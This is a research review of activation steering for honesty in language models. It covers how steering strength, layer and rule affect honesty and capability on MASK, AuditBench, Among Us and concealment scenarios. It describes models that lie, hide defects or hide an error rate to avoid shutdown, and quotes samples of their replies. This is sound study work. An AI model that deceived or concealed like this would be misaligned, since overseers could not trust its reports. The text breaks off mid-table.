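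Mistral's results may show a limit of the schedule. In the formula as printed, no layer gets a coefficient above 1. If Mistral needed strong steering at one particular layer, widening the curve would only add steering at other layers.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Even a well-placed honesty vector may be less effective than prompting or fine-tuning. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared all three methods on models trained to be dishonest and concluded that steering worked less well than the other two. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post that accompanies the paper by Herbster and colleagues, reports that Wang and colleagues' steering reduced dishonesty by about 15%. After a reduction of that size, a model that had lied 50% of the time would still lie 42.5% of the time.

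The post compares this with a cut in dishonesty of about 60% on MASK, where steering raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The two figures come from different models and different kinds of dishonesty, so they do not show which vector is better. The MASK scores also can't be compared directly with Góral and colleagues' scores. The gap between the unsteered score of 53.6% and the smaller models' 18.9% to 27.0% probably reflects differences in how evasive replies were scored more than differences in honesty.

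*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* attributes much of the gap to the examples Wang and colleagues used to make the vector and the layer where they added it. The layer explanation has some support. In the post's sweep, honesty peaked sharply at about 30% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B, and at about 50% in a Qwen model. Góral and colleagues' best single layer for the smaller Llama was also about 30% of the way through. An experimenter who tried only the middle of a Llama model could miss the peak and find steering weak at every coefficient.

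*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on both explanations. It studies two Qwen3 models whose developer trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, a more natural setting than a model that researchers have trained to lie. The models often give false answers about these topics but sometimes give correct ones, so they must have learned at least some of the facts. This removes much of the doubt about whether a model that answers falsely has learned the correct answer.

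Casademunt and colleagues reused one of Wang and colleagues' vectors, which comes from a single contrastive pair. The model has instructions to deceive in both versions of the pair, but admits this in one and denies it in the other. They computed a second vector as a difference of means over a separate dataset. For each vector, they tried layers at 50% and 75% of the model's depth and tuned the strength on 10 questions before testing on 90 others. The two vectors performed about equally well.

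Steering with either set of examples was not among the methods that Casademunt and colleagues name as the most reliable. Those were fine-tuning on general honesty data, putting examples of truthful answers in the prompt, and having the model continue plain text without the usual chat formatting. The choice of layer is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the post found the peak at 50% of the depth in a related Qwen model. The two sets of examples were quite different but gave similar results, which is weak evidence that the data wasn't the problem, although both sets could have been poor. The steering strength may have been wrong, since ten questions are very few for choosing it.

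Fine-tuning does not always improve honesty more than steering does. Góral and colleagues used a method from *Representation Engineering* to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B toward the same honest–dishonest contrast that they used for steering. This raised honesty on both models, but steering with the Gaussian schedule raised it more. The result may depend on what the fine-tuning teaches. Casademunt and colleagues trained their models on direct examples of the behaviour they wanted: honest answers given after instructions to deceive, and confessions to an earlier deception. Góral and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce a vector, which can teach only what the vector contains.

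### Truthful answers that are also informative

Performance on factual questions also depends on what the model knows, a factor MASK was built to exclude. Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention in 2023 and tested it on TruthfulQA. They trained a classifier on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, chose the heads with the most accurate classifiers, and shifted the output of those heads in the direction associated with true answers. Herbster and colleagues credit the method with establishing the practice of finding where a model encodes a concept and then intervening there.

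Li and colleagues found that increasing the strength of the intervention made answers more truthful but less helpful, so a score combining truthfulness with informativeness rose to a peak and then fell. This happened partly because TruthfulQA counts declining to answer as truthful. For illustration, suppose that four increasing strengths give these rates of truthful and informative answers, and that the combined score is the product of the two rates.

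| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 40% | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Informative | 95% | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Combined score | 38% | 54% | 53% | 34% |

On truthfulness alone, steering seems to keep working up to the highest strength. On the combined score, a strength of 1 is best, and the highest strength leaves the model slightly worse than no steering. A combined score can peak because stronger steering starts to remove useful answers faster than false ones, even if the vector still pushes the model toward truth.

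### Common misconceptions

*Representation Tuning* (Ackerman, 2024) tested Llama-2-13b-chat on TruthfulQA questions about misconceptions and superstitions, converted into forced choices between two answers, which removed the option of not answering. In one question, about why matadors wave red capes, the choices are that red capes are traditional and that the colour angers bulls. Ackerman computed the model's honesty vectors from pairs in which an honest persona labels a statement correctly and a dishonest persona labels one incorrectly.

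Steering had little effect on these questions. Ackerman then fine-tuned the model to build in the same direction, using one training objective that rewards activations for pointing along the honesty vector and a second, weaker one that keeps the text fluent. The tuned model was significantly better at distinguishing the truth from the misconception, without any vector being added at run time.

The tuned model's training data were general true or false statements, such as that the largest flower in the world is the daisy, which were unlikely to teach it much about matadors. If it chose the right answer more often, the information was probably already in the network, and steering had failed to bring it out.

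There are two reasons to interpret these results cautiously. First, in a two-way choice, a model can score better by learning a general habit, such as distrusting the more familiar answer, without using any knowledge of the subject. Second, Ackerman used simple factual statements, on which the model already did well, to choose the layers and multipliers for steering. A setting tuned on misconceptions might have had a larger effect, so the weak result measures steering at one strength and doesn't establish its maximum effect.

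On open-ended questions, steering and tuning were closer in effect than the significance tests suggest. Ackerman had two language models judge which of two replies was more honest. On 20 morally ambiguous questions, one judge preferred the steered model's reply 12 times and the original model's 4 times, with 4 ties. It preferred the tuned model's reply 13 times and the original's 3 times, again with 4 ties. Only the second result passes the usual threshold for significance, though the two differ by a single question. When the judges compared steered and tuned replies directly on 41 questions, they favored the tuned replies, but not significantly.

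Steering toward dishonesty worked much better than steering toward honesty. The same judge found the original model more honest than the steered one on 16 of the 20 questions, and less honest on only 1. Huan and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when they steered toward and away from types of lie. Part of the reason here may be that a chat model with no motive to lie is already fairly honest, which leaves much more room to reduce its honesty than to increase it.

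### Models fine-tuned on wrong answers

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found a steering direction by contrasting fine-tuned models instead of prompts. For each of five models with 1.4 billion to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and another on plausible wrong answers. Subtracting the first copy's average activations from the second's gives a direction from correct toward wrong. Zolfaghari added this direction to the activations of the copy trained on correct answers and counted how often its answers became wrong.

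A pilot with fixed doses had negligible or inconsistent effects. It included three runs on Gemma-2-2B and one on each of four other models, and two of these seven runs showed no effect. Such a result is hard to interpret because the same dose is relatively weaker in a model with larger activations, and the average activation norm at the steered layer ranged from about 29 in Qwen2.5-7B to 126 in Gemma-2-9B.

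Zolfaghari then restated the dose as a multiple of each model's activation norm. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, with the signs of the doses reversed so that positive doses steer toward correct answers. Each run used 60 questions per dose, and the Gemma-2-2B row shows the average of three runs.

| Model | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 80 | 53 | 78 | 55 |
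| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 60 | 43 | 43 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 55 | 45 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 | 48 | 47 | 46 | 59 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 55 | 48 | 50 | 55 | 50 |

Errors do not fall steadily from left to right in any row, although they would if the direction controlled correctness. In Llama, steering by one norm in either direction raised errors from 53% to about 80%. In the Gemma and Qwen models, errors were higher at both ends than in the middle. Steering toward correct answers lowered errors by no more than 5 percentage points in any run, which is 3 questions out of 60 and well within the noise.

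The pattern looks like damage to the models' output. Zolfaghari read five replies for each model and dose, and found coherent answers at a dose of zero but frequent repetition of single words or short strings at doses of one norm or more. The scoring method marks each reply correct or incorrect according to which reference answers, correct or incorrect, it resembles more, so even gibberish produces an error rate. Zolfaghari draws no conclusion from the experiment about whether the direction affects honesty.

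Norm calibration put doses on a common scale, which made the models comparable, but it does not show which doses to use. Even the smallest dose in the table was very large, as long as the activation vector itself (a relative dose of 1) and five times the relative dose that Raj used to compare layers. The whole usable range may be between 0 and 1, where Zolfaghari took no measurements.

The direction had other problems. In four of the five models, Zolfaghari steered at layer 1, 2 or 3, because a classifier could already separate the two copies' activations there almost perfectly. Successful honesty steering usually acts on much later layers. The classifier failed when Zolfaghari reworded the questions. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong example above a correct one, fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. A vector so closely tied to the wording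 of particular questions would control truthfulness poorly at any steering strength.

### Missing knowledge as a ceiling

An honesty vector can make a model say what it believes, but it has no way to supply a fact that the model never learned. This gives honesty and factual accuracy different ceilings. Consider a model under pressure to lie that has to choose between two answers. Let k be the share of questions on which its belief is correct and h the rate at which it states its belief. It answers correctly when it honestly reports a true belief or contradicts a false one, so if h is the same for true and false beliefs, its accuracy is

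A = kh + (1 − k)(1 − h).

If the model is right more often than not, A rises toward a maximum of k as h approaches 100%. Suppose k is 70%, the model is initially honest 60% of the time, and each unit of dose triples the odds of an honest answer.

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 60% | 82% | 93% | 98% |
| Correct answers | 54% | 63% | 67% | 69% |

Each increase in steering strength raises the log-odds of honesty by the same amount, but accuracy rises by 9 points, then 5, then 2, and levels off at 70%. Accuracy alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the vector's effect is saturating. Steering also makes the model more likely to repeat misconceptions it has learned, which slightly offsets the gain in accuracy.

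Estimates of k for TruthfulQA are well below 100%. Zou and colleagues' classifier for the largest Llama 2 chat model was right at most about 70% of the time. Before any fine-tuning, Zolfaghari's classifiers separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.84. These estimates are rough, since a classifier can miss knowledge the model has or pick up on differences in style. But they suggest that a model's activations contain only part of what it would need to answer every question correctly, and that an honesty vector would not bring accuracy close to 100% at any strength.

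Missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for the low scores elsewhere. False beliefs do not lower a model's MASK score. Missing knowledge could cap the score only through examples on which the model has no stable belief, and only if the scoring counts those examples against it. Llama's score of 38.0 is therefore probably due more to the vector, its placement or the pressure to lie than to missing knowledge. The censored Qwen models had learned at least some of the facts they withheld, and other methods elicited those facts more reliably than steering did. Ackerman's tuned model also did better on misconceptions than steering had, apparently without learning new facts.

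A model's knowledge limits how accurate steering can make it, but accuracy often levels off below that limit for other reasons. An experiment could separate the two cases by asking each question neutrally several times, then plotting one dose-response curve for the questions the model usually gets right and another for those it usually gets wrong. If missing knowledge is the limit, the first curve should approach 100% while the second stays low at every dose. If the first curve levels off well below 100%, the steering is at fault.

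## Tests where the model hides a failure or defect

In several studies, the prompt tells the model about a mistake it made, a defect in a product it sells or a danger that only it knows about, and somebody then asks about it. Because the prompt contains the fact, missing knowledge cannot explain a dishonest answer. Herbster and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on steering strength in this setting, because they compare three rules for applying the same honesty vector. One rule steers every token equally, and the other two steer only tokens whose activations look dishonest.

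### Three rules for applying one vector

All three rules use a token's projection, ρ, which measures how far its activations lie along the honesty direction. The classifier that supplies the direction also supplies m, the boundary between projections that look dishonest (below m) and those that look honest (above m).

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) reuses Herbster and colleagues' vector for Qwen3.6-27B and lists its measurements at layer 32. The boundary between honest and dishonest replies is almost exactly 0. Honest training replies have an average projection of 2.62, with a standard deviation of 0.55, and dishonest ones average −2.76, a gap of 5.38. The gap is smaller for individual tokens. On twelve prompts that pressed the model to lie, tokens averaged −1.91 under a dishonest instruction and 1.02 under an honest one.

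Take a token with ρ = −1.9, which is typical of a dishonest reply.

- **Fixed coefficient.** This is the ordinary steering rule, which adds α gaps to every token. With α = 1 the token moves to −1.9 + 5.38 = 3.5. With α = 5 it moves to −1.9 + 26.9 = 25.0.
- **Target projection.** This rule first checks whether ρ is below m. If it is, the rule moves the token to a target α standard deviations above the honest average. With α = 0 the target is 2.62, and with α = 36 it is 2.62 + 36 × 0.55 = 22.4. Tokens above m stay where they are.
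- **Mirror projection.** This rule makes the same check and then adds 2α(m − ρ). With α = 1 it adds 3.8, which reflects the token across the boundary to 1.9. With α = 4 it adds 15.2, and the token lands at 13.3.

The larger coefficients in these examples are the ones that Herbster and colleagues selected for Qwen. The table applies them to three tokens.

| Projection before steering | Fixed, α = 5 | Target, α = 36 | Mirror, α = 4 |
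|---|---|---|---|
| −1.9 (clearly dishonest) | 25.0 | 22.4 | 13.3 |
| −0.2 (barely dishonest) | 26.7 | 22.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 (honest) | 27.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The target rule pushes a barely dishonest token almost as hard as a clearly dishonest one, while the mirror rule hardly moves the barely dishonest token. Coefficients of 5, 36 and 4 push the clearly dishonest token by 5.0, 4.5 and 2.8 gaps respectively, all far past the honest average.

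### How much honesty each rule restored

Herbster and colleagues tested the rules on 112 new scenarios of the kind they had used to build the vector, steering the model under the dishonest instruction. A second language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for honesty, using a note of what the steered model should have disclosed, and scored coherence separately. The researchers tried every layer with five to seven coefficients per rule, then chose the setting with the highest honesty score that kept at least 90% of the coherence seen under an honest instruction. The best layer was layer 26 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B.

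| Condition | Llama honesty | Llama coherence | Qwen honesty | Qwen coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest instruction, unsteered | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Dishonest instruction, unsteered | 24 | 94 | 31 | 94 |
| Dishonest, fixed coefficient | 75 | 89 | 80 | 93 |
| Dishonest, target | 77 | 87 | 66 | 92 |
| Dishonest, mirror | 62 | 89 | 54 | 93 |

Steering recovered between 55% and 77% of the lost honesty on Llama and between 37% and 78% on Qwen. The two-point difference between the fixed and target rules on Llama is within the standard error of about 3 points. The mirror rule's lower scores are harder to attribute to noise, but a weaker push could explain them. On Qwen, scores fell from 80 to 66 to 54 as the push fell from 5.0 to 4.5 to 2.8 gaps.

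Herbster and colleagues tested fixed coefficients from 1 to 5, target coefficients from 0 to 36 and mirror coefficients from 1 to 4. In five of the six combinations of model and steering rule, they chose the highest coefficient tested, so a larger one might have raised honesty further. For the fixed rule on Llama, they chose 4 over the maximum of 5. The selection rule could have rejected 5 for either lower honesty or poor coherence, so it is unclear from the choice alone whether honesty rose or fell between 4 and 5.

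Two other measurements support the ranking of coefficients. When the scoring model compared pairs of replies instead of grading them one at a time, it ranked the coefficients in nearly the same order. Herbster and colleagues measured how probable each steered reply was under the unsteered model when that model was instructed to be honest. On Llama, replies under the target and mirror rules were most probable near the chosen settings. Under the fixed rule, replies became less probable at higher coefficients, which suggests that the text was drifting from what an honest model would write.

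The choice of which tokens to steer matters as much as the steering strength. The scores in the table come from steering both the prompt and the reply. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply, at the same layers and coefficients, Llama's honesty score was 38 under the fixed rule and 42 under the other two, barely half of most of the scores in the table. Qwen's scores fell to between 39 and 47. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the dishonest instruction before the reply begins. If so, part of the gain comes from the model following that instruction less closely, and the result may not fully apply to models that deceive without being told to.

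### Lost capability and repeated text

A steered model can write coherent sentences and still perform much worse. Herbster and colleagues tested Llama at the chosen settings on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Huan and colleagues also used. Accuracy fell from 82.2% without steering to 78.9% under the mirror rule, about 69% under the fixed coefficient and 65.8% under the target rule.

They also used AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's answers. A win rate of 50% means no loss. The mirror rule scored about 42%, but the fixed and target rules each scored about 9%. Raising the fixed coefficient from 4 to 5 cut its win rate to 3%. These same settings scored 87 to 89 for coherence, which covers fluency, grammar and relevance but not the overall quality of an answer.

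The target rule is supposed to leave honest text alone, so its losses are surprising. Herbster and colleagues explain that ordinary text on Llama projects close to the honesty boundary or below it, so the target rule treats many harmless tokens as dishonest and moves them to a distant target. The mirror rule also acts on those tokens, but it moves them only slightly because they are close to the boundary. On Qwen, the target rule lowered the MMLU score by only 0.6 points. Whether the target rule harms performance depends on where ordinary text falls, which a researcher cannot learn from honest and dishonest examples alone.

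Steering can also make a model repeat itself more as a conversation goes on. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 five-turn conversations about failures with several parts, such as publishing a live access key or Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A simulated user asked about one hidden part per turn. On Llama, all three rules kept honesty and coherence close to the honest baseline, but they differed in how often the model reused sentences and phrases from earlier turns. Reuse was highest with the fixed coefficient, lower with the target rule, and near the honest baseline with the mirror rule. Within any single reply, fewer than 5% of four-word sequences were repeats under all three rules, so a one-turn test would have missed most of the problem.

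Casey and colleagues found a more severe case with the target rule on Qwen. They replayed one recorded 40-turn game at each coefficient and let the model write private notes of any length.

| Target coefficient | Unsteered | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated four-word sequences | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 9.8% |

At α = 36, one reply repeated a block of four sentences for 976 tokens. The model's earlier replies remained in its context, and the block came back in 14 consecutive turns. In the games that Casey and colleagues scored, a 300-character limit on the notes kept such loops from appearing. A coefficient of 36 was therefore usable only with short notes, although this comes from a single replayed game.

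### Other kinds of dishonesty

Herbster and colleagues applied the same vectors to several tests unlike the one they trained on. They tested a fixed coefficient on only one of them, MASK.

| Test | Unsteered | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty, Llama | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| MASK honesty, Qwen | 63.2% | 78.8% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| MASK honesty, Llama trained on risky financial advice | 46.2% | not tested | 79.4% | 74.6% |
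| Among Us, wins by the honest team, Llama | 49% | not tested | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench, hidden behaviours found, Llama | 42–44% | not tested | 83–91% | 83–91% |

On MASK, the fixed coefficient did about as well as the targeted rules, so the argument for targeting depends on its side effects rather than on greater honesty. Llama's gains were largest for lies about known or supplied facts and smaller for lies about statistics.

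Among Us is a game in which two impostors must lie to the other players to win. Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors, who then lost far more often. Impostors would also lose more often if steering made them worse at the game. The researchers say they left out the fixed coefficient for this reason, since the targeted rules restore honesty without measurable capability loss. But that isn't true of the target rule on Llama, where it lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. The mirror rule's 80% is better evidence that honesty caused the losses. Steering also raised the honest team's win rate on Qwen, where the target rule did little damage.

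*AuditBench* (2026) is a set of models, each trained to hide a particular behaviour, which an investigating AI agent tries to uncover. Its own honesty-steering tool used a fixed coefficient. In a sweep from 0 to 2 at layer 40, larger coefficients exposed more hidden behaviour but made replies less coherent, and the researchers settled on 0.75. With that tool, the investigator found only 35% to 39% of the behaviours, slightly fewer than without steering. Herbster and colleagues credit their improvement to both the targeted rules and better training examples. They also steered at layer 26 in their main tests, whereas honesty at layer 40 would probably have been well past its peak. Separating these causes would require testing a fixed coefficient with the new vector at the new layer.

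The model trained on risky financial advice had become harmful in many ways unrelated to finance, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. A steering vector computed before that training still raised the model's MASK score above the original model's 56.3%. The training had also raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering reduced it only to 24.2% with the target rule and 20.8% with the mirror rule.

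Casey and colleagues, two of whom worked on the Herbster study, varied the steering strength in a game where nobody tells the model to deceive. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that does not share it, and an agent that enters the fourth loses a point. Only the steered Qwen model knows which room is the bad one. The researchers counted lies, silence and luring another agent into the bad room as deception, and ran 49 games per setting with the target rule.

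| Target coefficient | Unsteered | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive games | 86% | 67% | 35% | 4% | 0% |

Even a coefficient of 0 moves each dishonest-looking token's projection to the honest average, but the model still deceived in two thirds of the games. Matching that average at one layer was not enough to prevent deception, which may be why the best settings go so far past it.

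The share of fully honest games rose from 6% at α = 0 to 39%, 67% and then 92% as the steering coefficient α increased. These steps are gains of 2.3, 1.2 and 1.7 in log-odds. With so few games, they are consistent with a constant gain per unit of α, and the effect shows no sign of levelling off. Honesty left the model worse off in the game. It got a food room to itself in 80% of games without steering and 27% at α = 36.

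### Deception that the model chooses for itself

In *Caught and Corrected* (July 2026), Glover built a steering vector using only deception that nobody had requested. Glover used 48 scenarios that gave a model a reason to hide something, such as a faulty product, its own mistake or a finding that could get it shut down. A second language model graded about 6,900 replies. The vector was the difference between the model's mean activations for honest and deceptive replies at one middle layer, and Glover scaled the steering strength to the size of the model's activations.

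The steering test was harder than the original scenarios because Glover added an explicit order to keep the problem hidden. Without steering, between 0% and 7% of replies were honest. Steering raised the rate in all four models.

| Model | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest replies when steered | 77% | 89% | 99% | 88% |

When a prompt asked the model to answer honestly, even if the truth is inconvenient, only 1% to 11% of replies were honest. Glover notes that steering worked better in larger Gemma models, but three models from one family are weak evidence for a trend, and the much larger Llama model did no better than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Glover also tried four related vectors, and the best one varied by model, so a single vector chosen in advance might do somewhat worse.

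On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best usable dose was 1.2, and a dose of 2.0 made the output unusable. In one scenario, the model has an error rate of 12% and faces removal if the rate exceeds 5%. Without steering, it reported a "slight uptick" and a "standard 3.2%". At a dose of 1.2, it reported the 12.0% but described it as an apparent measurement error. At 2.0, it repeated phrases such as "I need to cover it" and "I need to say it" without answering. The grader marks such replies as non-answers, so the rate of honest answers would rise with the dose and then fall, forming an inverted U.

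Even at the best steering strength, the model's statements were not always accurate. In another scenario, the steered model was selling a battery that loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. It admitted the defect but exaggerated it, saying that the battery "degrades completely" and that the problem was "unfixable". The grader still gave this reply a deception score of zero.

The effect depended on the choice of layer as well as the steering strength. Depending on the model, Glover could use the vector to detect deception in anywhere from 17 to 60 layers, but could restore honesty by steering in only 3 to 9. In the smallest model, steering worked only in two narrow bands around layers 14 and 16. A vector that works well for detecting deception at a given layer may therefore have no effect when added there.

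In one of Luikham's scenarios, the model is not told to deceive. It compiles safety logs for a factory where a missing guard led to an injury, and an honest report would bring heavy fines. The table shows omission scores (lower is more honest) for three vectors that did not match the best vector's steady improvement.

| Source of vector | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception, response tokens | 49.7 | 31.8 | 26.3 | 61.1 |
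| Uninstructed deception, last prompt token | 49.7 | 25.8 | 14.0 | 23.3 |
| Uninstructed deception, response tokens | 49.7 | 37.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 |

All three curves improve and then worsen, and the third does so after the smallest dose. Incoherence is a plausible cause for the third, whose coherence score fell from 100 to 56. It is a weaker explanation for the second vector, whose replies still scored 99 for coherence at the highest dose. At a coefficient of 1.5, the first vector did no better than random vectors, which scored between 40.2 and 63.8.

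The poor result in the third row does not fit well with Glover's results, since Glover's vectors also came from the response tokens of uninstructed deception. Luikham added vectors at 14 layers, while Glover added one at a single layer. The combined effect across layers in Luikham's experiment may have been too large for that vector, but neither study varied the number of layers at a constant dose.

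### How wide the usable range is

The width of the usable range varies greatly between these experiments. For Glover's smallest model, the output collapsed at a dose between 1.2 and 2.0, less than 1.7 times the best dose. Luikham's best vector reduced omission at every coefficient from 0.5 to 1.5, a threefold range, but the worst one helped only at 0.5. Herbster and colleagues describe the fixed coefficient as brittle, because small changes in layer or strength cause sharp losses, and the targeted rules as less sensitive.

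Raw coefficients exaggerate that difference. They range from 0 to 36 for the target rule and from 1 to 5 for the fixed rule, but on the average dishonest token in Qwen, the target rule's push grows from 0.8 to 4.5 gaps, close to the fixed rule's 1 to 5 gaps. At Qwen's best layer, the output also stayed coherent with a fixed coefficient of 5, the top of its range. Coherence at a well-chosen layer therefore gives little reason to prefer targeting.

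Preserving capability is a better reason to use the target or mirror rule instead of a fixed coefficient. Herbster and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama, using a vector against abusive language. With the fixed coefficient, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 37% at α = 1, 6% at α = 3 and 1% at α = 4. With the target and mirror rules, it stayed between 44% and 53% over their full ranges. For honesty on the same model, only the mirror rule kept most of this advantage.

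In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B at its middle layer while it played roles with an unfavourable fact to hide. The largest steering strength at which none of their directions broke the model was 0.3 times the activation norm. At that strength, a direction toward deception cut the disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two random directions had no such effect. This limit is for steering every token at one layer, so the model might tolerate a stronger intervention that skips most tokens.

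When only dishonest tokens are corrected, the average shift over a reply also depends on how many tokens the rule corrects. It equals the share of tokens corrected multiplied by the average shift on those tokens, whereas a fixed coefficient shifts every token. Casey and colleagues found that the target rule corrected 63% of tokens under a malicious instruction and 21% under an honest one. If those shares hold at α = 36, the average shift is about 15 units under the malicious instruction and 5 under the honest one, compared with 27 under either instruction for a fixed coefficient of 5.

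The amount of steering applied also falls as the text becomes more honest. In replies to the malicious instruction, the share of corrected tokens dropped from 73% in the first half to 49% in the second. This feedback may explain why Herbster and colleagues found that the total change in activations stayed fairly constant as the target and mirror coefficients rose. It would tend to flatten the dose-response curve at high coefficients and delay collapse, even if each unit of steering remained equally effective.

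A targeted rule could also limit how much steering can improve honesty, because it never changes a dishonest token that falls on the honest side of the boundary. In Casey and colleagues' check, 21% of tokens from dishonest replies fell on that side, and increasing the coefficient would not affect them directly. Yet the same rule on the same model made 92% of games fully honest, apparently because correcting some tokens changes the ones that follow.

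## Surveys across many behaviours and individual prompts

The experiments on lying and concealment each cover a few tasks, and most report averages over prompts. Broader surveys show that, for many behaviours, the effect rises and then falls as the intervention gets stronger. Studies of individual prompts show that the average effect can level off even while the steering vector keeps working as well as before on each prompt.

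### Fifty behaviours at coefficients from 1 to 20

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours. These included personas such as a pirate, personality traits such as extraversion, misaligned behaviours such as deception, style habits such as double spacing, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. They computed a difference of means at layer 15 and added it with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

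Trait scores generally rose to a peak at a low to moderate coefficient and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. The two declines are probably linked, because an incoherent reply no longer shows traits such as extraversion or pirate-like speech.

The choice of coefficients makes the fall look more prominent than it might in practice. Bas and Novak describe no rescaling of their vectors, so their sweep should run from 1 to 20 times the gap between the averages. The largest coefficient is four times the largest fixed one that Herbster and colleagues tried. Most of the sweep would therefore lie beyond the usable range, with few points on the rising side of the curve.

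A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering, possibly because a habit such as double spacing can survive in text that no longer makes sense. Personas and style habits peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier. Steering toward public figures worked worst, and the replies lost quality early.

Bas and Novak also compared steering with simply telling the same model to play the part. The table shows average trait scores.

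| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Personas did worse than personality traits here, although they had higher peaks in the sweep. The two analyses may average over different coefficients, and Bas and Novak do not reconcile the results. They conclude that steering can adjust a disposition but cannot inject knowledge, such as the facts of Curie's life. However, the model scored 89.1 when prompted to be a public figure, so it must have had much of the relevant knowledge, and the vector failed to bring it out.

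### Honesty-related traits in the survey

The survey covers honesty only through misaligned behaviours, including deception, manipulation, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). A positive coefficient steers the model toward each of them. Bas and Novak count deception and hallucination among the most steerable behaviours. Steering raised the hallucination score more than 60 points higher than prompting did.

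These results provide little evidence about how much a vector can increase a model's honesty. Ackerman found steering toward dishonesty more effective than steering away from it, as did Huan and colleagues, so success in one direction does not imply success in the other.

The hallucination score may also partly reflect a general decline in the quality of the replies. Across all the steered replies, relevance averaged 44.0 and coherence 49.3, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompting. An off-topic reply that makes random claims could get a high hallucination score even if steering did not specifically push the model toward making things up.

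### Separation and the number of examples

Bas and Novak tested whether behaviours with more widely separated positive and negative examples had higher trait scores under steering, which would help researchers predict whether a vector will work before running a sweep. The correlation across the 50 behaviours was −0.045 (p = 0.76). With a sample of that size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.32 to 0.24, so the result rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

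Their measure of separation is also unclear, because they describe it in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores between the two sets of examples. The outcome was the final trait score, not the change from the unsteered model, so a trait that the model shows without steering would count as a steering success.

The number of examples did matter. For a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose and caused collapse only at higher coefficients. Bas and Novak attribute this to reduced noise, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose the true difference between the averages has length 3, and the random error in estimating it has length 10/√n for n pairs. The error is then about 3.2 with 10 pairs and 1 with 100. At a coefficient of 5, both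 vectors push 15 units in the right direction, but the 10-pair vector also pushes about 16 units in irrelevant directions, compared with 5 for the 100-pair vector. If the irrelevant part does much of the damage, the 100-pair vector can be used at a higher coefficient before the text breaks down.

### The propensity curve and the steerability score

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), at University College London and the safety research organisation FAR AI, showed that a vector often affects some prompts differently from others, which the survey's averages do not reveal. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, they steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the sets cover a model's personality or attitudes, and the others include TruthfulQA and a sycophancy test.

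Each question has one option that matches the target behaviour, y₊, and one that does not, y₋. The model's propensity for the behaviour is

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋),

where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the log-odds of choosing one option over the other.

Tan and colleagues plotted the average of m against the coefficient, using seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They took the idea of this plot, called a propensity curve, from Rimsky and colleagues. Their steerability score is the slope of the straight line that best fits the curve. A score of 2 means that each unit of the coefficient adds about 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

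The score summarises how strongly a vector works, but it can't be used to find a ceiling or a peak. All three constructed curves in this table have a steerability of exactly 2.

| Coefficient | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Levels off | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
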